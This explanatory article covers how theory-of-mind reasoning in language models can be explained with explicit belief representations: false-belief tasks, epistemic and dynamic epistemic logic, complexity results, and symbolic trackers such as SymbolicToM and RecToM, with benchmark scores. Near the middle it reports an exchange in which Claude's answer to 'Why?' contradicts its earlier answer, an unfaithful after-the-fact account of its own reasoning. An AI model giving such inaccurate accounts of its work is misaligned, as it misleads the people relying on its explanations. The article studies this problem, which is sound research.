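# Explicit belief representations for explaining theory-of-mind reasoning in language models

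## What does it mean to explain a language model's reasoning about beliefs?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to reason with them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article, where they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists have since studied how children develop it. The same question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can read a short story and answer questions about what its characters know, want or wrongly believe. One way to study these answers is to write out who believes what in an explicit belief representation, which can be a graph, a logical formula, a series of planning states or a table of probabilities. A representation that agrees with a model's answer may or may not explain why the model gave it, and it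 takes some care to determine which.

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) use a short story in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. Its two characters, Alice and Bob, start out in the same room, which also contains a basket and a box. Alice leaves after putting some celery in the basket, and while she is away, Bob moves the celery to the box. The question is where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery when she returns.

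The answer is the basket. Alice missed the move, so she still believes what was true when she left, and Bob is in a position to know that. The answer also depends on assumptions that the story leaves out but human readers make without effort: Alice is not watching through the keyhole, Bob noticed her leave, and nobody has told her about the move.

Questions about the story differ in how deeply they nest beliefs, and this depth is called the order of belief. "Where is the celery?" concerns no belief at all. "Where will Alice look?" concerns what Alice thinks, which is a first-order belief. The question about what Bob thinks Alice thinks is second-order, and adding more people gives higher orders. Not everyone counts orders the same way. The MoToMQA test counts the person answering as a level, so its levels five and six contain only three or four nested beliefs by the count in *Beyond Belief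 Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The celery story is a false-belief task, a test in which a character misses a change, so the right answer depends on what the character believes and not on what is true. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave children an early version in 1983, about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. A child who only keeps track of the chocolate will give the wrong answer when asked where Maxi will look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the correct cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

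In May 2023, two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-3, also got the celery question wrong. Both answered that Bob would expect Alice to look in the box. ChatGPT added a reason that reads like an explanation: Bob had moved the celery, so he would assume that Alice expected it in the new place.

### What there is to explain

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. To generate a reply, a program repeatedly picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In computing the probabilities, the network produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which it computes anew for each text. If the network has any record of where Alice thinks the celery is, that record is somewhere in the activations. The activations aren't labeled, so no one can find the record just by looking at them.

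Models also produce written reasoning. Researchers found some years ago that a model solves more problems when it is prompted to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, either with worked examples or just with the words "let's think step by step". Developers have since built this into the training. The resulting reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, because their training rewarded text that led to verifiably right answers (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*). The activations produce these plain-English steps in the same way as they produce the answer, so the steps are output and not a transcript of the computation.

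Suppose someone writes three lines about the celery story: Alice thinks the celery is in the basket, Bob thinks it is in the box, and Bob thinks Alice thinks it is in the basket. What do these lines describe?

Explicit belief representations may describe the beliefs of the characters in a story. One can then check them against the story, without reference to a language model. But what a character believes depends partly on what readers take for granted about the world. Sclar and colleagues tested people on a story template in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen and Oliver then moves an object from a basket to another container. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of the human answers matched the official one, that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, since people assume that a pantry is in the kitchen, where Ethan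 now is.

The lines may instead describe what a model's answers imply. An observer who sees only the questions and replies can look for beliefs about Alice and Bob that fit the replies, but sometimes none do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an example from 2024 in which Mary picks up a can of crisps, unaware that they are mouldy, and walks to the till. The model correctly answered that Mary did not know about the mould, but then often predicted that she would report it, which would require her to know about it.

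Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, make this kind of inference statistically. They had people and models play an employee who chooses on each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer, played by an algorithm, chooses whether to inspect. They then compared how well three formulas predicted the employee's choices. The first used only the past rewards from each option, the second used a forecast of the opponent's behavior based on past moves, and the third also allowed for the opponent's reaction to the player's own moves. The third, which amounts to second-order belief, fitted the human players best. A good fit shows that someone plays as if they held such beliefs, but the researchers warn that identical choices need not come from the same process.

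Finally, the lines may describe what the model computes. This is a much stronger claim, because it requires that something in the activations represent Alice's belief separately from the celery's real location, and that the answer depend on it. Right answers alone cannot establish that. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of evidence: what a model does, what researchers can decode from its activations, and what happens when they alter those activations. For decoding, they use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. Even if a probe finds Alice's belief, the model may not use it, and a powerful enough probe may have computed the belief itself. A causal intervention, in which researchers alter the activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted, comes closest to testing the claim.

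### Correct, plausible and faithful

An explanation of a model's answer can be correct, plausible, or faithful, and people easily confuse these qualities. It is correct if the beliefs it states are those the story supports, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing as a reason for the answer. It is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer, which makes faithfulness the only one of the three that concerns the model itself.

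Suppose a model answers "the basket", and the answer comes with this account: Alice left before the celery was moved, and Bob knows she did, so Bob thinks she will look where she put it. The account is correct, and most people would find it plausible, but it is faithful only if the model reached its answer that way. The model may instead have picked the first container in the story. It may have matched the text to one of the many published false-belief stories and returned where the object was before the switch. Or it may have worked out where Alice will look and ignored Bob. In each of these cases, the answer and the account are still correct, but the account is unfaithful because the model didn't use Bob's view of Alice.

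The last route is plausible. You and colleagues found that when two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answered second-order questions directly, most of their wrong answers gave the last-named person's own belief. The celery story can't reveal this error, because what Alice believes and what Bob thinks she believes are the same. The error would show if Alice watched the move through a window without Bob noticing. She would then look in the box, Bob would still expect her to look in the basket, and a model that ignored Bob would give the wrong answer. There is also a hint of the first-container route. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better on fifth-order questions than on fourth-order ones. You and colleagues suspect that this is because the answer to the deepest question is one of the earliest places in the story, so a model that just names an early place may be right.

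In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think that much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind comes from mixing up two questions: whether models give the answers that people give, and whether they compute them as people do. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test. Some animals and small children reach for their own forehead when they see in a mirror that there is a red dot on it, and psychologists take this as a sign that they recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and it would pass the test without recognising itself. Studies with positive results on theory of mind in language models have mostly looked at the answers, while those with negative results have mostly used altered stories to investigate the computation.

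A faithful explanation need not describe humanlike reasoning. A model might track Alice's belief by a method no human brain uses, and an accurate description of that method would be faithful. It might also be implausible to readers if it were a long list of operations on activations. An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect, because the reasoning it describes is wrong. In 2023, ChatGPT reasoned that Alice would expect the celery in its new place. We can't tell from the text alone whether this accurately described a bad process or rationalized an answer that arose in some other way.

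### Before the answer or after it

It matters when an explicit belief representation is produced. An intermediate representation is produced before the answer, which is then computed from it. SymbolicToM, the method of Sclar and colleagues, first builds graphs of what each character believes about the world, then gives the language model only the story sentences that belong to the graph the question is about. For the celery question, this is the graph of what Bob thinks Alice thinks. The method also shortens the question to "Where is the celery?", so the model no longer has to consider Alice or Bob. The graph helps to explain the answer because a different graph would have given the model different sentences. However, it explains the answer of the whole system, graph-builder and model together, and not how the model would handle the story unaided.

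A chain of thought also comes before the answer, but it is an intermediate representation in this sense only if the answer depends on the content of its steps. The model still has access to the whole story when it answers, so it can reach "the basket" with or without using the steps it has written.

A post-hoc reconstruction is a belief representation that someone creates afterwards to explain an answer that was produced without it. Examples include the formulas that Sohail and colleagues fitted to players' choices, and a model's reply when a user asks why it gave an answer. De Haan and colleagues had to rely on such replies for some models. The summaries displayed by OpenAI's GPT-5 often left out most of its reasoning, so they asked it for its reasons after it had answered.

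One exchange shows that the reasons a model gives may have little to do with its answer. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label on it and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Asked what Jake believes is in the box, Claude, Anthropic's model, with its thinking mode off, answered Nike shoes and added that the label would override his memory of what he had put in. Asked "Why?", it argued that Jake would believe the box held toys, because he had put them there himself and knew the label was false. The second account is correct and plausible, but it cannot be a faithful account of the first answer, because it supports a different one. If Claude had answered "toys" at the start, the same explanation would have looked like its reasoning.

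A post-hoc reconstruction is made to agree with the model's answer, so that agreement is weak evidence that the reconstruction is accurate. Such reconstructions can still be useful, because some may be accurate and many systems offer no other explanation.

### How well current models do

Models from the past year or so make few mistakes on the classic theory-of-mind tests. De Haan and colleagues gave five model set-ups three first-order and three second-order false-belief stories. Four got full marks on both, and the fifth, Grok-3-mini, lost marks only on the second-order stories. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how models spread probability over several containers. GPT-5 put close to 100% on the container where the character believed the object was, while the older GPT-4o-mini put 12–35% there. Larger models also seem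 to do better. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which sensitivity to what characters know increased with model size. The same paper says it is contested whether any of this amounts to theory of mind.

Language models start to fail theory-of-mind tests when the wording changes. In the best-known case, from 2023, Tomer Ullman described a transparent bag full of popcorn with the label "chocolate". Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was chocolate. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, and the newer models solved most of them. Nearly every model still failed when the container was transparent, or when the object lay on things instead of in them, where anyone who came in could see it. GPT-5 earned half marks on the transparent container,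 and all the other scores on these two changes were zero. In Claude's reasoning summary, the second was described as a "classic false belief task", although it no longer was one. These are very few stories, and de Haan and colleagues argue that the changes are harder than they look because one has to picture the scene. Van Duijn and colleagues nevertheless conclude something similar from the wider literature. They find that frontier models match people on static tests, but that small alterations to a test can change the result.

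Depth is a problem of its own. You and colleagues built a set of questions in which each further layer of belief depends on a different event in the story, so that a model cannot answer a fourth-order question from one scene that everybody witnessed. In October 2026 they reported these scores for models that answered directly, without a chain of thought:

| Correct answers (%) | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
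|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

With extended thinking switched on, the mean at fourth order was 60.5%, though the two figures may not be based on exactly the same questions. However, Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which models including OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini tended to be less accurate on three theory-of-mind benchmarks as their reasoning grew longer, and nobody has yet explained why.

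People also find fourth- and fifth-order questions hard. In a small pilot by You and colleagues, participants read three stories that they could not reread, then answered a third of all the questions correctly and about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order ones. A low score on those questions is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks something people have.

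## How can beliefs about beliefs be written in logic?

The three statements about the celery story, on what Alice thinks, what Bob thinks and what Bob thinks Alice thinks, are easy to write as formulas. Let *basket* mean that the celery is in the basket, *box* that it is in the box, and B(Alice, p) that Alice believes p. The statements then become B(Alice, basket), B(Bob, box) and B(Bob, B(Alice, basket)), and the order of a belief is the number of nested Bs. These formulas are only shorthand until there is a rule for B that determines whether they are true. The usual rule goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*.

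### Possible worlds

A possible world is one way the facts could be. The celery might be in the basket in one world and in the box in another. One of the worlds is the actual one. Each person has an accessibility relation, which we can picture as a set of arrows between worlds. If one of Alice's arrows leads from world w to world v, then in w she considers v possible. Alice believes a statement p in w if p is true in every world her arrows lead to from w.

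If all of Alice's arrows lead to worlds where the celery is in the basket, she believes *basket*, whether or not it is true. If some of her arrows lead to basket worlds and the rest to box worlds, she believes neither *basket* nor *box*, but she does believe that one of them is true. A second-order belief depends on following two arrows in a row. Bob believes that Alice believes *basket* if each of his arrows leads to a world from which all of her arrows lead to basket worlds. Alice's arrows can differ from world to world, so Bob may believe that she has a belief she doesn't actually have. Third-order beliefs take three arrows, and so on, with no new rules.

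### Why beliefs can be false and knowledge can't

Logicians describe different notions of belief and knowledge by the axioms they satisfy. Each axiom below except K corresponds to a condition on the arrows. Here, B stands for what one person believes or knows.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq | Whoever believes p, and that p implies q, believes q | None |
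| D | ¬(Bp ∧ B¬p) | Nobody believes both p and not-p | At least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | Whoever believes p believes that they believe it | Where two arrows in a row lead, a single arrow leads too |
| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | Whoever doesn't believe p believes that they don't | If arrows lead from one world to v and to u, an arrow also leads from v to u |
| T | Bp → p | Whatever the person believes is true | Every world has an arrow to itself |

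The standard logic of belief, KD45, consists of the first four axioms. S5, the standard logic of knowledge, also has T, which makes D redundant. Knowledge can't be false because T requires every world to have an arrow to itself. The actual world is then always among those a person considers possible, so anything true in all of them is true in the actual world. Without T, all of Alice's arrows can lead away from the actual world, so she can be wrong about the celery even though her beliefs are consistent.

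Some logicians reject part of the list. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, notes that Hintikka accepted 4 but rejected 5, and that others have argued against both. They all keep K and D.

KD45 has no axiom that connects one person's beliefs with another's, and false-belief tasks depend on this. If I know that you know p, then I know p too. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* uses the Sally-Anne task to show why the same must not hold for belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who passes the task believes that the marble isn't in the basket and that Sally believes it is. If the child had to share any belief it attributed to Sally, it would also believe that the marble is in the basket, and D rules out such contradictory beliefs.

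The task is also impossible under the opposite rule, that people expect others to believe whatever they believe themselves. ChatGPT's explanation of its wrong answer about the celery followed this rule.

### How events change beliefs

A possible-worlds model describes a single moment. Dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change what agents know or believe, can take us from the moment before Bob moves the celery to the moment after. In 1998, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Slawomir Solecki proposed treating events much like worlds. An event model lists the events that may be happening. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen, and in later versions also a postcondition, which states the facts that the event changes. As with worlds, each person has arrows between events. If one of Alice's arrows leads from event e to event f, then when e happens,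 she thinks f may be happening.

An operation called the product update combines the old worlds with the events:

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true in that world. The pairs are the new worlds.
2. Give each pair the facts of its old world, with the changes in the event's postcondition.
3. Draw an arrow for a person from (w, e) to (v, f) if that person had an arrow from w to v and has one from e to f.

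The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the event that really happened. In the third step, Alice considers a new situation possible only if she considered the old situation possible and thinks the event may have happened.

### The celery story, step by step

After Alice puts the celery in the basket and leaves the room, she and Bob both know where she put it, so a single world, w, is enough. In w, *basket* is true and *box* is false, and Alice and Bob each have one arrow, from w back to w.

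The event model has two events. In *move*, Bob moves the celery, so the postcondition makes *basket* false and *box* true. In *nothing*, no facts change. Neither event has a precondition. When *move* occurs, Bob knows it, so his arrow leads from *move* to *move*. Alice believes nothing happened, so hers leads from *move* to *nothing*. Both have an arrow from *nothing* to itself, since neither would believe the celery had been moved if it hadn't.

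The product update gives two new worlds, (w, move) and (w, nothing). Everyone's only old arrow led from w to w, so the arrows between events determine all the new ones:

| World | Where the celery is | Bob's arrow leads to | Alice's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, move), the actual world | Box | (w, move) | (w, nothing) |
| (w, nothing) | Basket | (w, nothing) | (w, nothing) |

One can now read off the beliefs, starting each time from the actual world:

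- **Alice's belief:** her only arrow leads to (w, nothing), where the celery is in the basket. So B(Alice, basket) is true, and her belief is false.
- **Bob's belief:** his only arrow leads back to the actual world, where the celery is in the box. So B(Bob, box) is true.
- **Bob's belief about Alice's:** Bob's arrow leads to the actual world, and from there Alice's leads to (w, nothing), where the celery is in the basket. So B(Bob, B(Alice, basket)) is true.

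The same table can be used to answer other questions. For example, Alice believes that Bob believes the celery is in the basket, and Bob believes that she believes this. Concluding that Bob expects her to *look* in the basket requires an assumption outside the logic, that people look for a thing where they think it is.

This derivation is Bolander's treatment of the Sally-Anne task with the names changed. In *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*, Gattinger (2019) recomputed that treatment without listing any worlds. He used a variable for whether Anne had moved the marble, a formula stating that the marble is in the basket exactly if she hadn't, and another limiting the situations Sally considers possible to those in which Anne hadn't moved it. Together, these imply by ordinary true-or-false logic that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot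 Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes building this kind of reasoning into a humanoid robot.

### Who decides what Alice missed?

The derivation is sound, but it relies on an event model whose writer had already decided that Alice would mistake *move* for *nothing*. Bolander shows the problem by shortening his story so that Sally never leaves the room. Anne's action is unchanged, so it should have the same event model, but under that model Sally ends up believing that the marble is in the basket even though she watched Anne move it.

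He fixes this by making the arrows between events depend on the facts. "Alice sees Bob" becomes a fact like *basket*, true in some worlds and false in others. Alice's arrow from *move* leads to *move* in worlds where she sees Bob and to *nothing* in worlds where she doesn't. The same event model then works whether or not she is in the room, and her leaving the room is an event that makes "Alice sees Bob" false.

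This also handles the variant in which Alice watches through a window and Bob doesn't notice. Before the move there are two worlds, both with the celery in the basket. In the actual world, Alice sees Bob and knows that she does. Bob's arrow leads to the other world, where she doesn't see him. After the move, Alice's arrow from the actual world leads back to it, so she believes the celery is in the box. Bob's arrow leads to a world where the celery is in the box but Alice missed the move, and from there her arrow leads to a world where it is in the basket. So Bob wrongly believes that Alice believes the celery is in the basket. Bolander works through an equivalent story about a chocolate bar and proves that an ordinary event model needs at least three events to produce this result. The arrows in the three-event model already have the pattern of the final answer.

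It's easy to make mistakes when writing beliefs about beliefs in logic. *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) describes one in mA∗, a language for describing planning problems with several agents. Its rules let a modeller state the conditions under which Sally observes an action, but checked those conditions only in the actual world. When Sally secretly watched the move, the rules wrongly made Anne believe that Sally knew about it. Buckingham and colleagues corrected this by checking the conditions separately in each world, including the worlds that only Anne considers possible.

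Bolander wants each step of a story to correspond to a formal action in an obvious way, without the person who formalises it adding information. He calls this "faithfulness", meaning that the formulas match the story, not that they show how a language model reached an answer. He thinks his method comes much closer to this goal, but he doesn't claim that it makes the translation automatic. Someone still has to notice that a character who leaves the room can no longer see what happens in it.

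A harder case arises when somebody tells Alice the truth. Suppose Bob announces that the celery is in the box, and we model this as an event with the precondition *box*. Only (w, move) survives the update, because *box* is false in (w, nothing). But Alice's only arrow from the actual world led to (w, nothing), so she now has no arrows at all. By the rule for belief, she believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible. Since there are no such worlds, she believes every statement, including that the celery is and isn't in the box. A person would change her mind instead, and modeling that requires ranking worlds by plausibility, so that Alice can fall back on a possibility she had thought unlikely. Bolander leaves out false-belief tasks with untruthful announcements for the same reason.

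### Lists of beliefs

Possible worlds also describe a mind indirectly, because one must first specify which situations Alice considers possible and then derive her beliefs from them. Lorini objects that the standard approach doesn't explain where these possibilities come from, and he reverses the order. He starts with a belief base for each person, which is a list of the statements that the person explicitly believes. A statement on the list can be about someone else's list.

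In the celery story, Alice's base could be {basket} and Bob's {box, "Alice explicitly believes basket"}. A common ground contains what everyone takes for granted, such as that celery in the basket isn't in the box. A situation is possible for Bob if it agrees with the common ground and makes everything in his base true. He *implicitly* believes whatever is true in all such situations. This approach still uses worlds and arrows, but derives them from the bases.

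Bob has implicit beliefs that aren't on his list. The celery is in the box, so by the common ground it isn't in the basket, and he implicitly believes that. In every situation he considers possible, *basket* is on Alice's list, so by the common ground she implicitly believes that the celery isn't in the box. Bob therefore implicitly believes that Alice implicitly believes this, although neither his belief nor hers is on a list.

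A short list is easy to read and edit, and it resembles what someone might write down to explain an answer. But it leaves more unspecified than the possible-worlds version, in which Alice believes that Bob believes the celery is in the basket. Her base {basket} doesn't imply this because it contains nothing about Bob, so we would have to add that belief. Lorini's logic also has no formulas for events. It describes what follows from the lists at one moment, so somebody has to change the lists when Bob moves the celery.

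### People who believe every consequence

The best-known objection to possible-worlds models of belief is that they imply people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, however long the proof. If q follows from p, then q is true in every world where p is true, so anyone who believes p also believes q. Someone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe all the theorems that follow from them. People would also believe every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, mention this problem, known as logical omniscience, and note that one may want to model agents with limited reasoning to avoid it.

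Belief bases offer a partial answer. Explicit beliefs don't have to include their consequences, so Bob can have p and "p implies q" on his list without having q. He can even have "p and q" without "q and p". Implicit belief is still omniscient, since it satisfies K and includes every logical truth. Lorini thus separates what someone actually holds to be true from what they could deduce from it with unlimited time.

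The distinction is useful for describing language models, which sometimes state premises and miss the conclusion, but it doesn't cover every failure. The model discussed earlier correctly answered that Mary didn't know her crisps were mouldy, then predicted that she would report the mould. A belief base can represent a reasoner who doesn't conclude that she won't report it. But if the reasoner also accepts that people report only what they know about, then predicting that she *will* report it makes the base inconsistent, and no situation is compatible with it. Lorini excludes such bases. Shvo and colleagues allow for agents who believe p and also believe not-p without believing the contradiction "p and not-p", but they don't commit to a particular account of how such agents reason.

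### What it costs to compute

The celery story took one update and two worlds, but the calculation can be much harder in other cases. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) examines dynamic belief update, the problem of deciding whether a statement about beliefs is true after a given series of events from a given starting point. The paper proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves such problems quickly in all cases.

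The trouble is that if each event model has up to e events, u updates can multiply the number of worlds by as much as e to the power of u. With two events per update, thirty updates could turn one world into more than a billion.

Van de Pol and colleagues used parameterized complexity to find out which features of a problem make it hard. This method tests whether a problem becomes manageable when some of its features stay small. They considered the number of agents, the number of basic facts, the size of the preconditions, the size of the question, its order of belief, e and u. The only case they proved manageable was the one in which e and u are both small. Keeping just one of them small isn't enough. For example, the problem can be hard with few agents, few events per update and a short question if there are many updates and facts.

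The difficulty doesn't come from the order of belief. The problem is already hard for first-order questions, and it is manageable at any order when e and u are small. So this result doesn't explain why people struggle with "I think that you think that I think", or why the language models that You and colleagues tested did so much worse on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones. van de Pol and colleagues point out that a task can strain someone's working memory without being computationally hard.

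These results also concern the worst case, and false-belief stories are usually far from it. Bolander's formalisations never needed more than four events per update. If Bob moved the celery thirty times while Alice was out, the update would produce over a billion pairs, but arrows from the actual world would lead to only two, one in which all the moves happened and one in which none did. A program could discard the rest as it went along. Van de Pol and colleagues caution that the numbers may be small because the experimental stories are simple, and whether everyday situations are as simple is an open empirical question.

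A more compact notation helps in practice but doesn't remove the worst case. Listing worlds is wasteful when there are many independent facts. In a card game, for example, every possible deal needs its own world. Model checkers such as SMCDEL therefore describe the set of worlds with a formula, as Gattinger did for Sally and Anne. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) proved in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* that belief update remains PSPACE-complete in this form. Even questions about a single moment, which are easy to answer from a full list of worlds, become PSPACE-complete, because the formula can be exponentially shorter than the list. The formulas still outperform the lists in benchmarks.

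## How is a story turned into a record of what each character believes?

To work out the beliefs in the celery story with an event model, someone first has to read the story, list its events and decide which ones Alice missed. Several programs now automate these steps. They use a language model to interpret the sentences and ordinary code to keep some or all of the records. The programs differ mainly in how they divide the work between the language model and the code.

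### One graph for each chain of characters

SymbolicToM, a 2023 method by Sclar and colleagues, records beliefs as belief graphs. Each graph has a node for each person, object, container and room, and an edge for each relation between them, such as "the celery is in the basket". It represents what one character believes about the world, or what one character thinks another believes about it. A separate global graph represents the actual state of the world.

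The user chooses the highest order of belief, m, and the program keeps one graph for every chain of m characters. It pads shorter chains by repeating the last name, so it stores what Bob thinks as what Bob thinks Bob thinks, which is always equivalent in KD45. With n characters, there are n to the power of m graphs. The celery story has two characters, so it needs four graphs at second order. A story with three characters would need nine at second order and twenty-seven at third.

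The program reads the story one sentence at a time and updates the global graph in four steps:

1. **Find contradictions.** A model trained to recognise contradictions compares the sentence with every edge in the graph. "Bob then moves the celery into the box" contradicts "the celery is in the basket".
2. **Add the new facts.** A language model describes the result of the action, "The celery is in the box", and another program turns this into an edge from the celery to the box. The graph contains only positive facts, so there is never an edge for "the celery is not in the basket".
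3. **Find the witnesses.** Everyone whom a path of edges connects to the new edge, however long the path, counts as having witnessed the event.
4. **Delete the contradicted edges.** This has to come last because the witnesses may be connected to the event only through the old edges.

The program then updates a belief graph only if everyone in its chain is a witness. It adds the new fact and everything else in the part of the global graph that contains the witnesses. So a character who enters a room learns what is in it, even if the story doesn't describe them looking around.

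When Alice puts the celery in the basket, the room connects both her and Bob to the basket, so all four graphs get the new edge. When she leaves, the program deletes the edge between her and the room. Bob's move then adds an edge from the celery to the box. Paths lead from there to the room and to Bob, but not to Alice. Bob is the only witness, so the program updates only the graph for the chain Bob–Bob:

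| Graph | What it describes | Where the celery is |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The world as it is | Box |
| Bob–Bob | What Bob thinks | Box |
| Alice–Alice | What Alice thinks | Basket |
| Bob–Alice | What Bob thinks Alice thinks | Basket |
| Alice–Bob | What Alice thinks Bob thinks | Basket |

The product update gave these same beliefs. If a third character, Charles, had stayed in the room with Bob, the move would have changed four of the nine graphs: what Bob thinks, what Charles thinks, and what each thinks the other thinks. The other five, which all involve Alice, would have stayed the same.

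The program stores each edge with the sentence it came from, so once it has selected the graph for a question, it can look up which sentences to give the language model.

### Secret witnesses

The search for witnesses serves the same purpose as the arrows between events in dynamic epistemic logic, but it is less expressive. The Bob–Alice and Alice–Bob graphs start empty, and an event changes both if Bob and Alice both witness it and neither otherwise, so the graphs are always identical.

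This causes no errors as long as everyone knows who is in the room. But in the variant where Alice secretly watches the move through a window, Bob thinks Alice believes the celery is in the basket, while Alice thinks Bob believes it is in the box. The graphs for these two beliefs can't differ, so at least one must be wrong, whomever the program counts as a witness. The planning language mA∗ had a similar flaw until Buckingham and colleagues corrected it.

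The rule can also count too many characters as witnesses. For example, Sclar and colleagues note that "Anne is in the USA" would make Anne a witness to everything that happens in the country. Their program also assumes that stories tell events in the order they happen.

### ToMi and its labels

Sclar and colleagues tested SymbolicToM on ToMi, a 2019 collection of computer-generated false-belief stories. The stories are made from six sentence templates, such as one for a character entering a room and one for a character moving an object. The questions concern what one character thinks, what one character thinks another thinks, where the object really is, and where it was at first. In the true-belief questions, the character saw the object being moved.

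| Correct answers (%) | GPT-3 Davinci alone | With SymbolicToM | GPT-4 alone | With SymbolicToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, true belief | 75 | 96 | 83 | 98 |
| First-order, false belief | 25 | 96 | 73 | 94 |
| Second-order, true belief | 14 | 93 | 36 | 98 |
| Second-order, false belief | 26 | 90 | 64 | 89 |
| Reality | 86 | 77 | 100 | 94 |
| Memory | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 54.0 | 91.7 | 76.0 | 95.5 |

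GPT-3 Davinci gained 38 points on average. On its own, GPT-4 did worse on second-order questions when the belief was true than when it was false, so its answers weren't just the object's real location. The method also made both models slightly worse at reality questions, and Flan-T5-XXL, a smaller model from Google, fell from 63% to 13% on them. The shortened story often mentioned only one container, and Flan-T5-XXL then tended to name a room instead of the container.

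ToMi's official answers aren't always right. In the earlier example, most people disagreed with the official answer once an apple went into a pantry, because ToMi stories often leave out which room a container is in. To get the official answer, a reader has to notice that Oliver is in the front yard and moves the object from the basket, then infer that the basket is in the front yard and that Ethan saw the object there before he left. The reader also has to know that ToMi stories include every room change.

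Sclar and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding sentences such as "The basket is in the front yard". They also corrected some second-order questions that earlier researchers had found mislabeled. The added sentences make the task fairer, but they also help SymbolicToM in particular. Without them, no path would lead from the basket to the people in the yard, and the program would find no witnesses when the story first mentions the object. Its scores may not carry over to stories that leave readers to infer such facts.

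### Altered stories and larger models

Models trained on ToMi also got high scores, but mostly by learning its templates. A version of GPT-3 trained on 6,000 ToMi examples scored 98.5%. Sclar and colleagues then rearranged the same kinds of sentences into three new sets of stories. The trained model got 51% on stories that joined two false-belief episodes, 68% on stories with three active characters and 32% on stories with four containers. GPT-3 Davinci with SymbolicToM, which was not trained on ToMi, got 92%, 91% and 90% on the same three sets. GPT-4 got 58%, 62% and 97% on its own, and answered every question correctly with SymbolicToM.

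SymbolicToM had more trouble with new wording than with new plots. When characters "slithered into" rooms and containers were "safeguarding" objects, it more often missed contradictions or extracted the wrong facts, but it still helped considerably with belief questions.

Sclar and colleagues argued that making models larger would not be enough to give them theory of mind, because the reasoning is symbolic and ordinary text leaves most of it implicit. Later results are evidence against this for tests like theirs. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and no belief tracker. It scored 99% on BigToM, a set of first-order stories in more natural language, and 88% on FANToM, in which people join and leave a conversation.

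SymbolicToM can lower newer models' scores. Hi-ToM, another test, has questions up to fourth order, and its characters tell each other things, some of them false. GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% on it with a chain of thought and 69.75% with SymbolicToM. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, scored 90.5% and 78%. Lei and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the conversations, which ToMi doesn't have and which SymbolicToM handles badly.

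However, these results don't isolate the effect of size, because newer models also reason in writing before they answer. Without that step, even recent models did badly on the fourth-order questions from You and colleagues.

### Filtering a filtered story

Lei and colleagues propose a different method, RecToM, which builds only the perspectives that a question asks about. It relies on a perspective filter, a procedure that keeps only the events a given character could have learned of. For higher-order questions, RecToM applies one filter to the result of another:

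1. A language model lists the facts that each event makes true or false. Ordinary code adds these up into a complete description of the world after each event, called a state. Remarks and questions don't change the state, but they can change what someone believes.
2. RecToM filters the story for the first person named in the question. It keeps the states that this person could observe and deletes the events they couldn't. In place of an unobserved state, it puts the person's previous belief, changed only by events they did learn of.
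3. It filters the result, not the original story, for the next person, and continues until it reaches the last person named.
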